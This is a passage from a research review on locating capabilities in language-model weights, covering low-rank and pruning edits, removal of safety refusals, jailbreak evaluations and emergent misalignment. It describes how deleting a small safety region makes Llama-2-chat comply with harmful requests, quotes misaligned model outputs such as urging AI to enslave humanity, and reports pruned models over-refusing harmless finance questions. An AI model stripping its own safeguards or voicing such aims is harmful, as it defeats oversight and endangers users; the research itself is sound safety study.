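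A large singular value means that the matrix strongly amplifies one input direction, but a particular capability may not use that direction. Python files, for example, might hardly ever produce inputs along it. Finding the directions that matter for coding therefore requires data as well as weights.

### Finding the directions that a dataset uses

Wei and colleagues bring in the data by decomposing a layer's outputs instead of its weights. Their method, ActSVD, has four steps.

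1. Run the model on examples of the capability and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X, with one column for each token of the response. Wei and colleagues used 128 examples.
2. Compute WX. Each column is the layer's output at one token.
3. Decompose WX and put its r strongest output directions, the top left singular vectors, into a matrix U.
4. Replace W with UUᵀW.

UUᵀ is a projection. It keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace of those r directions and discards the rest.

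This choice is the best available in a precise sense. The aim is to find a matrix Ŵ of rank r or less that changes the layer's outputs on the dataset as little as possible, which means minimising

‖WX − ŴX‖²

For any allowed Ŵ, the matrix ŴX has rank at most r. By the Eckart-Young theorem, no such matrix is closer to WX than UUᵀWX, the sum of the r largest singular components of WX. Setting Ŵ = UUᵀW achieves this minimum distance.

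Like Wanda, ActSVD measures only how much a change disturbs a layer's own output. But Wanda scores each weight separately, while ActSVD chooses all r directions to keep in a matrix together. Wei and colleagues left out a loss-based version because calculating gradients through a projection is difficult. They edited the model one block at a time and recomputed the outputs after each change, so the directions they found in later blocks reflected the earlier edits.

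One way to remove a capability is to delete its strongest directions, but this is very imprecise on its own. When Wei and colleagues deleted only the strongest safety direction out of 4,096 in Llama-2-7B-chat, accuracy on general tasks dropped from 0.58 to 0.38. This is probably because ActSVD doesn't subtract the average output before decomposing, so the strongest direction may mostly reflect what the outputs for all kinds of text have in common.

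### Protecting the retained capability

Wei and colleagues therefore run ActSVD twice, on the target data and on the retain data, and remove

ΔW = (I − P_retain) P_target W

P_target and P_retain are the projections onto the two sets of strongest directions, and I is the identity matrix. P_target W is the part of W that writes along the target directions. Multiplying it by I − P_retain removes the part that lies in the retain subspace, which leaves the amount to subtract from W.

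We can check how well this works on the two-entry layer. W is the identity, outputs on target data lie along (0.8, 0.6), and outputs on retain data lie along (1, 0).

| | Target output | Retain output |
|---|---|---|
| Original layer | (0.8, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Plain removal of the target direction | (0, 0) | (0.36, −0.48) |
| Removal with projection | (0.8, 0) | (1, −0.48) |

The retain output has a component of 0.8 along the target direction. Plain removal subtracts that component, 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.64, 0.48), which shifts the retain output by a distance of 0.8. The projection removes the first entry of this shift, leaving (0, 0.48), which reduces the damage to 0.48. But the target output then loses only its second entry and ends at (0.8, 0), so most of it survives.

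Some damage remains because the formula restricts the direction of the change in the layer's output, but not which inputs trigger the change. Retain text still triggers it because its outputs lie partly along the target direction. In this example, the part of the target direction outside the retain subspace points along (0, 1). Removing that whole direction from the layer's outputs would avoid the damage altogether, since the target output would become (0.8, 0) and the retain output would stay at (1, 0). Wei and colleagues' formula doesn't include this step.

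In a real layer, the retain data use nearly every direction to some extent. Protecting all of them would leave nothing to remove, so researchers have to choose how many to protect, just as they choose the thresholds p and q for weights. Wei and colleagues searched a wide grid of values for the number of directions to remove and the number to protect. In one of their best settings for Llama-2-7B-chat, they removed at most 6 directions per matrix and protected the 96 strongest retain directions. General accuracy stayed at 0.58, while the model complied with 71% of plainly worded harmful requests. Without projection, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy by 0.20.

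### Deleting the weak pieces of a matrix

An earlier method applied SVD to the weights themselves, without using data. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) kept only the strongest pieces of one matrix at a time, which they called layer-selective rank reduction (LASER). For each task, they tried different layers, matrix types and amounts of reduction, chose the best setting on 20% of the examples, and reported results on the other 80%.

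They found that models could often lose over 90% of a matrix's pieces without getting worse, and that some got better. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, answered 13.1% of the questions correctly in CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts. After a reduction in one layer, it answered 24.0% correctly with no further training. Llama-2-7B rose from 44.8% to 63.4% on a test of reasoning about what people know and believe, but improved by only two points on CounterFact. GPT-J did not improve on HotpotQA, a set of harder questions with longer answers. The gains came mainly from reducing the feed-forward matrices in later layers, while reducing early layers tended to do harm. General text quality got slightly worse, with GPT-J's perplexity on its training text rising from 4.8 to 4.9 or 5.0 depending on the matrix.

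Sharma and colleagues then looked at what the weak pieces contribute. On the questions that LASER fixed, the original GPT-J had mostly answered with common words such as "the" or "of". When they kept only the weak pieces, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They suggest that the strong and weak pieces produce conflicting answers, and that combining them results in a common word. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) offers a related explanation, that feed-forward layers store associations between words that often occur together, and truncating these layers lets the model infer more from the context.

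If this is right, strong and weak pieces of the same matrix can do different jobs. But LASER doesn't separate two chosen capabilities, because it has no retain data and its search picks the cut that helps most with one task. Later results also make it hard to say that useful abilities are in the strong pieces and noise is in the weak ones. In *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, Luan, Xu and Xu (2026) kept every piece but changed their relative strengths. They raised each singular value to the power 1 + α, then rescaled the values to keep their geometric mean the same. A negative α makes weak pieces stronger relative to strong ones, which is the opposite of what LASER does.

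At α = −0.15, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 55.1% on grade-school maths problems that it had to answer without written working. At the same setting, its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic exam, fell from 44.7% to 32.1%. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B did best on the maths problems at a positive setting, α = +0.10, where its accuracy rose from 86.4% to 89.8%. Luan and colleagues picked the best of nine settings using the same questions on which they reported accuracy. This inflates small gains like Qwen's, but it can't explain Llama's gain of 23 points. The effect of strengthening weak pieces seems to depend on both the task and the model.

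Two other studies give differing evidence on the same question. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that a model kept 62.6% of its performance on four language tasks with only its strongest pieces, which made up 5% of the sum of all singular values. Such tasks usually have two or three possible answers, so guessing could account for a good part of that. *Beyond Components* (2025) trained a mask to pick out the pieces needed for the indirect-object task, in which a model must work out, for example, that Bob receives the book when Alice and Bob go out and Alice gives a book away. The mask selected about 9% of the pieces, which reproduced the model's behaviour fairly well and much better than the same number of the strongest pieces did.

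### Ordering directions by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) orders directions by how much the model's loss depends on them, rather than by strength. It measures this dependence by curvature, which is how fast the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. In a trained model, where the slope is usually close to zero, a small move along a high-curvature direction raises the loss quickly, while a move along a flat direction barely changes it.

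Merullo and colleagues wanted to separate general skills from text that a model has memorised word for word. Across a whole dataset, shared skills should lie in high-curvature directions and memorised passages in flat ones. A single memorised passage depends very precisely on certain weights, so it has high curvature along its own directions. But each passage has different directions, so their average curvature over millions of tokens is mostly low. Directions that many different texts use keep a high average.

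Measuring this exactly is impossible for a large model, because the curvature of a matrix with 16.8 million weights is a table with about 280 trillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use an approximation called K-FAC, which needs only two much smaller tables per matrix.

1. From the layer's inputs on ordinary text, calculate the directions v₁, v₂, … along which the inputs are largest, with their strengths μ₁, μ₂, …
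2. From the gradients at the layer's output, calculate the directions u₁, u₂, … to which the loss is most sensitive, with their strengths λ₁, λ₂, …
3. Pair every output direction with every input direction. The pair (i, j) is a rank-one piece, uᵢvⱼᵀ, with an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ.
4. Write W as a sum of these pieces and delete the ones with the lowest curvature, keeping just enough to hold a chosen share of the total.

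If the output strengths are 10 and 1 and the input strengths are 5 and 1, the four pairs have curvatures of 50, 10, 5 and 1. The first pair accounts for 76% of the total, so a target of 60% keeps it and deletes the other three. In a large matrix, the remaining pieces combine so many directions that the edited matrix usually still has full rank, so the method is not strictly low-rank even though it deletes directions.

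Merullo and colleagues collected the two tables from about 20 million tokens, then edited two feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data. To test recall, they gave the model the first 64 tokens of passages it had memorised and checked whether it produced the next 48 exactly. It did so for 99.9% of the passages before the edit and 3.4% after. On a separate set of famous quotations, exact recall fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, a noticeable increase.

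BalancedSubnet, a learned mask that deletes individual weights, needs examples of memorised text to train on. It did nearly as well as the curvature edit on passages like those in its training set, where the model still recalled 6.0% of them, but the model could still complete 60.0% of the quotations. This suggests that the mask removed particular passages, while the curvature edit removed something that memorised passages have in common.

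The evidence that curvature is the right way to order the pieces is more mixed. Deleting the weakest singular pieces (the SVD edit) worked about as well in the 7B model, which still recalled 3.0% of passages and 17.5% of quotations at a similar perplexity. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1B model, which still recalled 27.7% of quotations after the curvature edit, compared with 39.6% after the SVD edit. Curvature also did better in a controlled test on an image classifier with 86 million parameters. Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of the classifier's training images, so that it could only memorise those labels. Both edits cut the share of these images for which it gave the random label from 81.6% to 3.5%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of them after the curvature edit, compared with 58.9% after the SVD edit. The curvature edit also raised its accuracy on new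 images from 67.0% to 71.7%.

The same edit to OLMo-2 7B affected other abilities very unevenly.

| Type of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a text provided | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Maths | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

In one maths problem, the edited model set out the same steps as the original but then added 20 + 80 + 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that exact calculation may need specialised directions that the model rarely uses for other text. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because a precise but rarely used mechanism would also look flat on average.

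Merullo and colleagues' edit barely reduced accuracy on relations that occur often in training text, such as a country's largest city, but it reduced accuracy on the chief executives of companies by 78%. LASER had the opposite effect in GPT-J, where it most improved accuracy on facts that were rare in the training data. The two studies used different models and layers, and they also had different aims. Sharma and colleagues chose the cut that most improved factual answers, while Merullo and colleagues chose the one that best suppressed recitation. It would therefore be too simple to conclude from either study that rare facts are in the weak directions. Merullo and colleagues also don't claim that their edit permanently erases memorised text, and they expect some of it to return with further training.

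### Training a low-rank change

ActSVD, LASER and the curvature edit all delete pieces of existing matrices. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, train a new piece whose purpose is to block one capability. They use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way of training a model cheaply, which freezes each matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W_new = W + (α/r)BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the change has rank at most r. α sets the size of the change. Fu and colleagues use r = 2 for the attention and feed-forward matrices.

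The target data are questions with one right and one wrong answer, such as "honey" and "milk" for what bees make. Training minimises the sum of

- log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer), which falls as the model loses its preference for the right answer
- the squared size of the change's own output on general text, which keeps the change almost inactive there
- two penalties on the entries of A and B, which keep the change small and concentrated in few places.

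The general text serves as the retain data. It protects ordinary language use, but no term in the sum directly protects any other capability.

On five tasks with Llama-3.2-1B, SCALPEL reduced accuracy on the target task by between 0.20 and 0.43, while perplexity on general text stayed between 11.1 and 11.2. The average score on a broad set of 24 capabilities started at 0.50 and stayed between 0.47 and 0.50. Eight other methods did worse. The best of them on the indirect-object task reduced accuracy by 0.38 but raised perplexity to 104. However, those methods only identify important components, which Fu and colleagues then disabled by adding noise. Only SCALPEL trained its edit to spare general text, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method best identifies the right components.

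Fu and colleagues ran a larger test on the instruction-tuned version of the same model, trying to remove each of the 24 capabilities in turn. The results varied more, and these are some of them.

| Capability to remove | Accuracy on it | Perplexity on general text | Score on all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.1 | 0.497 |
| Arithmetic | 100% → 0% | 11.1 | 0.516 |
| Translation | 82.5% → 57.5% | 11.1 | 0.513 |
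| Common sense | 94.9% → 56.4% | 12.4 | 0.379 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% → 24.1% | 17.2 | 0.426 |
| Language generation | 100% → 77.8% | 50.6 | 0.415 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% → 75.0% | 11.0 | 0.519 |

Arithmetic looks almost perfectly separable here, and language generation hardly separable at all. That makes sense, since a model can write fluent prose without adding numbers but can do little without producing language. The small differences are less reliable because each task had only 200 to 400 examples, with a tenth of them used for testing. The apparent gain in spatial reasoning could be a single question out of 40.

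The method also works better on some models than others. When it targeted common sense, accuracy fell by 0.38 in Ministral-8B and 0.36 in Llama-3.2-1B, but by only 0.10 in Qwen3-4B. Perplexity and general scores barely changed in any of the six models tested.

### Directions compared with single weights

Deleting weights and removing directions can't always produce the same changes to a matrix. Setting one weight to zero is a rank-one change, but the rank rises quickly as deletions spread across rows and columns. Deleting a random 1% of the weights in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix removes about 41 from each row, and the total change has close to full rank, so removing a small set of directions can't reproduce it. Removing one direction usually alters every weight a little, which deleting weights can't do. Percentages of weights and percentages of ranks, such as the 3% and 2.5% that Wei and colleagues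 report for safety, therefore aren't comparable.

Directions suit the residual stream better than the inside of the feed-forward block, for the reasons Ferrando and colleagues give. Inside that block, a direction mixes neurons that the network processes individually, while a weight-level deletion can cut a single neuron's link to one input without removing its other links. Splitting a matrix into directions also doesn't guarantee that each one has a separate function. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes models so that they can run with only the first few rank-one pieces of their matrices, and reports that this can suppress chosen capabilities with limited damage to others. But lowering the rank drops pieces from many matrices at once, so the result doesn't show that any single piece has a separate function.

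Working with directions also takes more compute. On one graphics card, a typical experiment by Wei and colleagues on Llama-2-7B-chat took 0.2 hours with set difference and 1 hour with orthogonal projection. For the 13B model, the times were 0.5 and 2 hours. These times are short, but searching over settings adds to them. LASER needs no data to decompose a matrix, but it still requires testing the model for each layer and each amount of reduction. SCALPEL needs a new training run for every capability, with 20 passes through the examples in the main experiments.

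### Suppressing a capability without locating it

A trained change can do more than a deletion can, so it is harder to interpret. Suppose a model computes 7 + 5 in its middle layers, after which its residual stream favours "12" over "13". A trained change in a later layer could detect text that looks like a sum and write something that cancels this preference. Accuracy would collapse even though the layers that do the addition still worked as before. ActSVD is much less likely to do this because it can only subtract projections of what a layer already writes.

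Other work on LoRA suggests this is a real possibility. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared the singular directions of models before and after training. In RoBERTa, an early language model, LoRA with a rank of 16 or less added strong new directions unlike any in the original matrices, which the paper calls intruder dimensions. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, mostly made small changes to existing directions. If SCALPEL's changes also rely on new directions, we may learn more from them about how to block a capability than about how the model produces it.

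Some of Fu and colleagues' results fit this reading. They aim to make right and wrong answers equally likely, but their loss keeps falling if the wrong answer becomes more likely. In two of their printed examples from the indirect-object task, the model ended up giving the wrong name a higher probability. The arithmetic result may be a more extreme case. For their main tests, they define accuracy as the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. By that measure, a model with no arithmetic ability should score about 50%. A score of 0% could mean that the model still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones but now gives the wrong ones a higher probability, unless ties count as errors.

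This affects what one can conclude from the position of the change. Fu and colleagues use the size of BA in each layer to measure how strongly that layer encodes the capability. They find that basic language tasks peak in early to middle layers, complex reasoning in middle to late layers, and creative tasks later still. This pattern is plausible, but the size of BA might instead reflect where each capability is easiest to block. Repeating the training from several random starting points would show whether the change always ends up in the same layers. Testing the model on the same sums in a different format would help show whether it had lost arithmetic or only its response to one kind of question.

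The low rank of the change is not strong evidence about the capability's size either. A rank-2 change to all seven attention and feed-forward matrices in each of Llama-3.2-1B's 16 layers has about 1.4 million adjustable numbers. Fu and colleagues also tried ranks of 1, 4 and 8. On common sense, rank 2 lowered accuracy by 0.21, while ranks 1, 4 and 8 each lowered it by only 0.03. On moral reasoning, rank 1 worked best. A rank-4 change can do anything a rank-2 change can, so if it does worse, the cause must be the training and not the number of dimensions the capability has. Fu and colleagues nonetheless interpret the weaker results at higher ranks as support for the idea that capabilities occupy few dimensions. They acknowledge that the two dimensions they found are enough to disable most capabilities but may not be the only ones, or the fewest possible.

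Deleting existing directions is safer, but it doesn't establish where a capability is located. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) examines small transformers trained to look up values in an artificial list. Researchers can search for the site that carries the answer by copying activations from one run into another or by deleting low-rank directions from the weights, but the two methods can identify different sites.

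## Can safety training be separated from general ability?

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests through safety training, also called alignment training, which comes after they have learned most of what they can do. Researchers have studied safety training more than any other test of separability, partly because its failures need explaining. Users find workarounds (jailbreaks), and further training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals.

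### The weights behind refusals

Wei and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights of two safety-trained models from Meta, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat. Their target data were harmful requests paired with the model's own refusals, and their retain data were ordinary instructions paired with answers. They measured safety by how many of 100 other harmful requests the model refused, and general ability by its average accuracy on six tests of reading, common sense and science.

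Deleting the weights that ranked highest for safety alone ended the 7B model's refusals but also cut its accuracy from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.38, since three of the six tests have two possible answers and the others usually have four. Some overlap between safety and general ability is to be expected, because a model has to understand a request for help with fraud before it can refuse it. The loss of safety is also hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as unsafe, so a model that could only produce gibberish would count as unsafe too.

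They then excluded the weights that also mattered for general ability, leaving about 3% of the weights. Deleting these made the model comply with nearly every harmful request, while accuracy stayed above 0.5. When they used directions instead of weights, the safety-only part was about 2.5% of the ranks. Removing it could leave accuracy at 0.58, though the model still refused some harmful requests. The result for directions is better evidence that general ability survives, because a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would erase two-fifths of the model's lead over guessing. The 13B model behaved similarly. *SafeSeek* (2026) later found a safety region in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that was also small and largely separate from general ability.

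Wei and colleagues infer that refusals are brittle because so few weights serve only refusals. They suggest using the size of this safety region as a measure of brittleness, alongside ordinary attack testing. The inference is reasonable, but a small region only shows that someone who picks the right weights can switch refusals off. It doesn't explain why rewording a request, which changes no weights, or fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset), which changes weights throughout the model, would also get past them. Wei and colleagues also found that freezing the safety region during fine-tuning gave little protection, so its small size can't be the whole explanation.

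In the opposite test, deleting the weights that ranked lowest for safety made the model slightly more resistant to attack and left its accuracy above 0.5. Deleting a random 10% of the weights took accuracy below 0.5 and made the model less safe. The ranking therefore seems to be informative about which weights matter least for safety as well as which matter most.

### Why probing attention heads did worse

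Probing is a more common way to look for a behaviour inside a network. Researchers train a simple classifier on the activations of one part, and if it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, that part must carry information about harm. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier for each of the 1,024 attention heads in the 7B model, and more than half of the classifiers were over 95% accurate. They then deleted the heads with the most accurate classifiers. At the same level of general accuracy, this always weakened safety less than deleting the region found by subtraction.

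An accurate classifier trained on a head's activations shows that the head contains information about whether a request is harmful, but not that the model uses this information to refuse. When half the heads can distinguish harmful requests, ranking them by accuracy gives little evidence about which ones matter. Heads are also large units with other functions, and probing doesn't use retain data to protect those functions.

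Feed-forward blocks may also be a better place than attention blocks to look for weights that affect safety but not general ability. Wei and colleagues found that safety and general ability shared fewer weights in the feed-forward blocks. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this by transplanting weights from safety-trained models into versions without safety training. In two pairs of models, feed-forward weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as attention weights did, on every set of harmful requests. The contributions didn't simply add up, though, since transplanting additional safety-trained blocks sometimes made a model refuse less.

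### Deleting the source of harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues reversed the question by looking for the weights that a model uses to write harmful answers and asking whether these could be deleted without affecting anything else. Their main experiments used the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. They deleted about 0.0005% of the weights, or about 40,000 in a model with 8 billion. This region is thousands of times smaller than Wei and colleagues', but the two teams studied different behaviours and used different versions of the score.

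A model that refuses every request looks harmless even if it could still write harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues therefore tested their models under several kinds of jailbreak, including one that disabled refusals. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complied with the request and how specific it was, so nonsense scored low. The test requests covered adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations.

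Harm scores fell in all three models under each of the main test conditions, but not always to zero. In the hardest condition, Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35, while the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 (14B) and 0.46 (32B). Across five further kinds of attack, the reductions ranged from 32% to more than 99%. The deletion took away much of the harmful ability, and nearly all of it in some settings, but the 32B Qwen model still scored too high to say the ability was removed. Where the deletion worked, the pruned models often got stuck in loops or repeated one character, though their answers to trivia questions were about as coherent as before.

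### What the deletion cost

Orgad and colleagues checked general ability with tests of world knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. These are some of the results for the two smaller models.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, intact | Pruned | Qwen2.5-14B, intact | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Average on standard language tests | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |
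| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 6.8 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Coherence of trivia answers (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The losses were small but consistent. The models also became somewhat worse at following instructions. Orgad and colleagues had used trivia accuracy to decide how much to delete, so their settings were not chosen to preserve instruction following.

Standard tests can also miss damage to topics close to the deleted one. Orgad and colleagues tested for this with harmless questions about personal finance, an area where models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. The intact Llama model fully answered 86% of the questions and refused 2%. After pruning, it answered 12% and refused 70%. The Qwen models began many of their replies with an apology (73% for the 14B model and 46% for the 32B) but usually went on to answer. For anyone using the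 pruned Llama model, these refusals would be a much more serious problem than losing four points of trivia accuracy.

### One mechanism or many

Orgad and colleagues tested whether a model uses separate weights for each type of harm by deleting weights chosen using one type and measuring the effect on another. They first removed every example that belonged to both types, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Deleting the weights chosen using malware also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm, and the effect carried over between every pair of categories they tested. The weight sets for different harms also overlapped with each other far more than with a set chosen using trivia.

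Orgad and colleagues conclude that harmful answers share a mechanism, but it is less clear what the answers have in common. The model might represent harmfulness as a single concept, or the weights might help it comply with any request of a kind it has learned to refuse. Pruning also affected the model's answers to the harmless finance questions, which fits the second reading better. Orgad and colleagues also say that the mechanism is closely tied to topics the model has learned to refuse.

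A control experiment tested whether the method would make any capability look separable. It used 1,000 trivia questions to look for the weights behind factual knowledge, which were then deleted in the same way. This time, trivia accuracy and the ability to give harmful answers declined together, roughly in proportion, in all three models. The method can therefore give a negative result, which makes the positive one more believable.

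But the comparison favours harmfulness. A specific answer to a harmful request usually needs facts, and the classifier gives specific answers higher scores, so a model that has lost its facts would probably score lower. The reverse isn't true, because recalling a fact such as the capital of Peru doesn't require knowing how to write malware. Factual knowledge is also only one capability. Orgad and colleagues don't claim that it is typical, and accept that others may separate cleanly.

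### What safety training changes

Orgad and colleagues think safety training creates the separation, based on comparing models before and after it. For each model, they tried deletions of different sizes and recorded the largest fall in the harm score among those that lowered trivia accuracy by no more than 5 percentage points. The middle column below shows results for a milder jailbreak, under which a model can still refuse. The last column shows results with refusals disabled, a condition they used only on chat models.

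| Model | Fall in harm score | Fall with refusals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 48% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety-trained | 92% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 94% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B, safety-trained | 96% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 18% | – |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 66% | 12% |
| OLMo-3-7B, base | 37% | – |
| OLMo-3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| OLMo-3-7B, after preference training | 98% | 83% |
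| OLMo-3-7B, after reinforcement learning | 99% | 73% |

In Llama, the deletion worked about twice as well after chat and safety training as it did in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. Mistral's chat model was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. Its harm score fell by 66% under the milder jailbreak but by only 12% with refusals disabled, so pruning had mostly made it refuse more.

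OLMo-3 is the most informative case because its developers published copies from successive stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, the deletion worked well only while the model could still refuse. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers, the deletion also worked with refusals disabled. Orgad and colleagues propose that training first adds a tendency to refuse, and that further training then concentrates the ability to produce harmful answers in a small set of weights.

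The Qwen models don't fit this account very well, because the deletion worked almost as well in the base versions as in the chat versions. Orgad and colleagues point out that the Qwen base models already refuse a good share of harmful requests, and suggest that their original training text contained examples of safe behaviour. That is plausible, but it means that only the other families show a clear contrast between base and chat versions. The percentages in the middle column are also based on different starting harm scores. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.59 as a base model and only 0.17 as a chat model, so there was much less harm to remove. The last column is a fairer comparison because, with refusals disabled, every chat model started between 0.60 and 0.79.

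Even in OLMo-3, each stage adds more training as well as a different kind. The improvement after preference optimisation might come from the method, its data, or simply the extra training, and Orgad and colleagues say that a more controlled experiment would be needed to tell. Separation also seems to depend on model size. Among the Qwen chat models, they found no separation at 1.5 billion parameters, some at 7 billion but with a considerable loss of general ability, and the best results at 14 and 32 billion.

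### Producing, refusing and recognising harm

Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between writing harmful answers and refusing to write them. When they deleted the region for harmful answers in Llama, the model's harm score under a jailbreak fell from 0.55 to 0.04, and its refusal rate without a jailbreak rose from 85% to 99%. When they instead deleted a region for refusal, the model refused only about a tenth of harmful requests and answered the rest fluently. Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern.

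This evidence is weaker than the double dissociations in neurology, because refusing and answering are alternatives. Making a model less likely to do one tends to make it more likely to do the other, whereas losing long-term memory doesn't improve a patient's short-term memory. The jailbreak tests partly avoid this problem, since they measure what a model can write once it has stopped refusing.

Refusal also depends on fewer layers than harmful answering does. In all three models, deleting only the part of the refusal region within a short run of neighbouring layers had the same effect as deleting the whole region. For harmful answers, reproducing the full effect required deleting the region across half of Llama's layers, and in the Qwen models even half weren't enough. Orgad and colleagues compare refusal to a gate in front of an intact ability. This may explain jailbreaks better than the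 small size of the safety region does, because a user who gets past refusal can still use the ability.

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether a model that can no longer write harmful text still understands it. They asked the models to explain why a request was harmful, or to say whether it was. Llama's score for explanations fell only from 4.6 to 4.2 on a scale of 1 to 5, but Qwen's fell from 5.0 to 3.9. Llama still recognised the harmful requests, but it also called 32% of harmless ones harmful, up from 2%. The researchers describe these abilities as largely intact, which seems to overstate how well they were preserved.

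Measuring the models' explanations required getting around their refusals. Without that step, the pruned Llama model refused every request for an explanation, and the pruned Qwen model refused 99%, up from 1% before pruning. A model that refuses this often wouldn't be much use to a content moderator, even if it still understands what it is asked to explain.

The effects of deleting other regions depended on the model. In Llama, removing the weights for explaining harm also destroyed the ability to give harmful answers, while trivia accuracy hardly changed. In Qwen, the same procedure made explanations worse but left the model able to write harmful text. Qwen could also lose the ability to recognise harm without much effect on its other harm-related abilities, but removing that ability from Llama caused general collapse. Answering and refusing were the only pair of abilities that could each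 be removed without removing the other in both models.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also undo safety training without any harmful request. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that they also behaved badly in ways unrelated to coding, which they named emergent misalignment. According to a Nature Asia summary (2026), the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity.

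The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the 20% figure comes from 8 selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on a broader set of 48. The broad misalignment can't come from the code alone, because it largely disappeared in a control experiment where Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course.

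*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes this from weakened refusal, in which a model merely becomes more willing to follow harmful requests. It also reports that the form of misalignment varies with the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice tend to recommend harmful actions.

Orgad and colleagues suggest that emergent misalignment may spread through shared weights. If one small set of weights supports many kinds of harmful output, training a model to give bad medical advice will strengthen those weights for the other kinds too. Deleting them before fine-tuning should then stop the misalignment from spreading. The researchers tested this with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. For each topic, they used 1,000 examples to choose the weights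 and another 5,000 to fine-tune the model. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was harmful, coherent and outside the fine-tuning topic.

Pruning substantially reduced emergent misalignment, and in most cases worked about as well when the weights to prune were chosen using data on a different topic. After training on bad medical advice, the unpruned Qwen2.5-14B told a user who was fed up with her husband to steal from him, while the pruned version suggested couples therapy. Deleting random weights of similar size had no such effect. Pruning sometimes had side effects, including a significant drop in Qwen2.5-14B's coding ability when the weights were chosen using the extreme sports data.

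Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models on the original fine-tuning topic and found that they gave advice as bad as the unpruned models did. The pruned models had therefore learned from the fine-tuning, and pruning had only limited how far the behaviour spread beyond that topic.

Another of their controls is evidence against a single mechanism. They removed the weights for answering harmful requests, then fine-tuned the models on the same three topics. If all harmful output depended on one set of weights, this should also have prevented emergent misalignment. It helped only occasionally, and much less than deleting weights chosen using the bad advice. There seem to be at least two sets of weights, one for complying with harmful requests and one for giving bad advice unprompted, each shared across topics.

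Other studies also suggest that different kinds of bad advice change the same parts of a model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examined three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same topics that Orgad and colleagues used. It ranked each model's attention heads by their contribution to misalignment, and three of the top five were the same in all three models. Some of the structure may exist before the fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how misaligned a model's answers would be after narrow training from its activations on the same questions before that training.

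Nadaf ran the most direct test of this idea in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model read identical answers twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful, and took the main directions in which its activations differed. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding them to a model that had not received the bad training made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

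Nadaf's method also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, whereas Orgad and colleagues' pruned models still learned it. The directions he removed may therefore be broader than the weights they deleted, and include part of what the model needs to give bad advice on any topic. He tried three ways of editing the weights after fine-tuning, but none removed the misalignment. Orgad and colleagues deleted their weights before fine-tuning, so their success doesn't show that pruning could repair a model that is already misaligned.

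## How well do coding, arithmetic and language separate?

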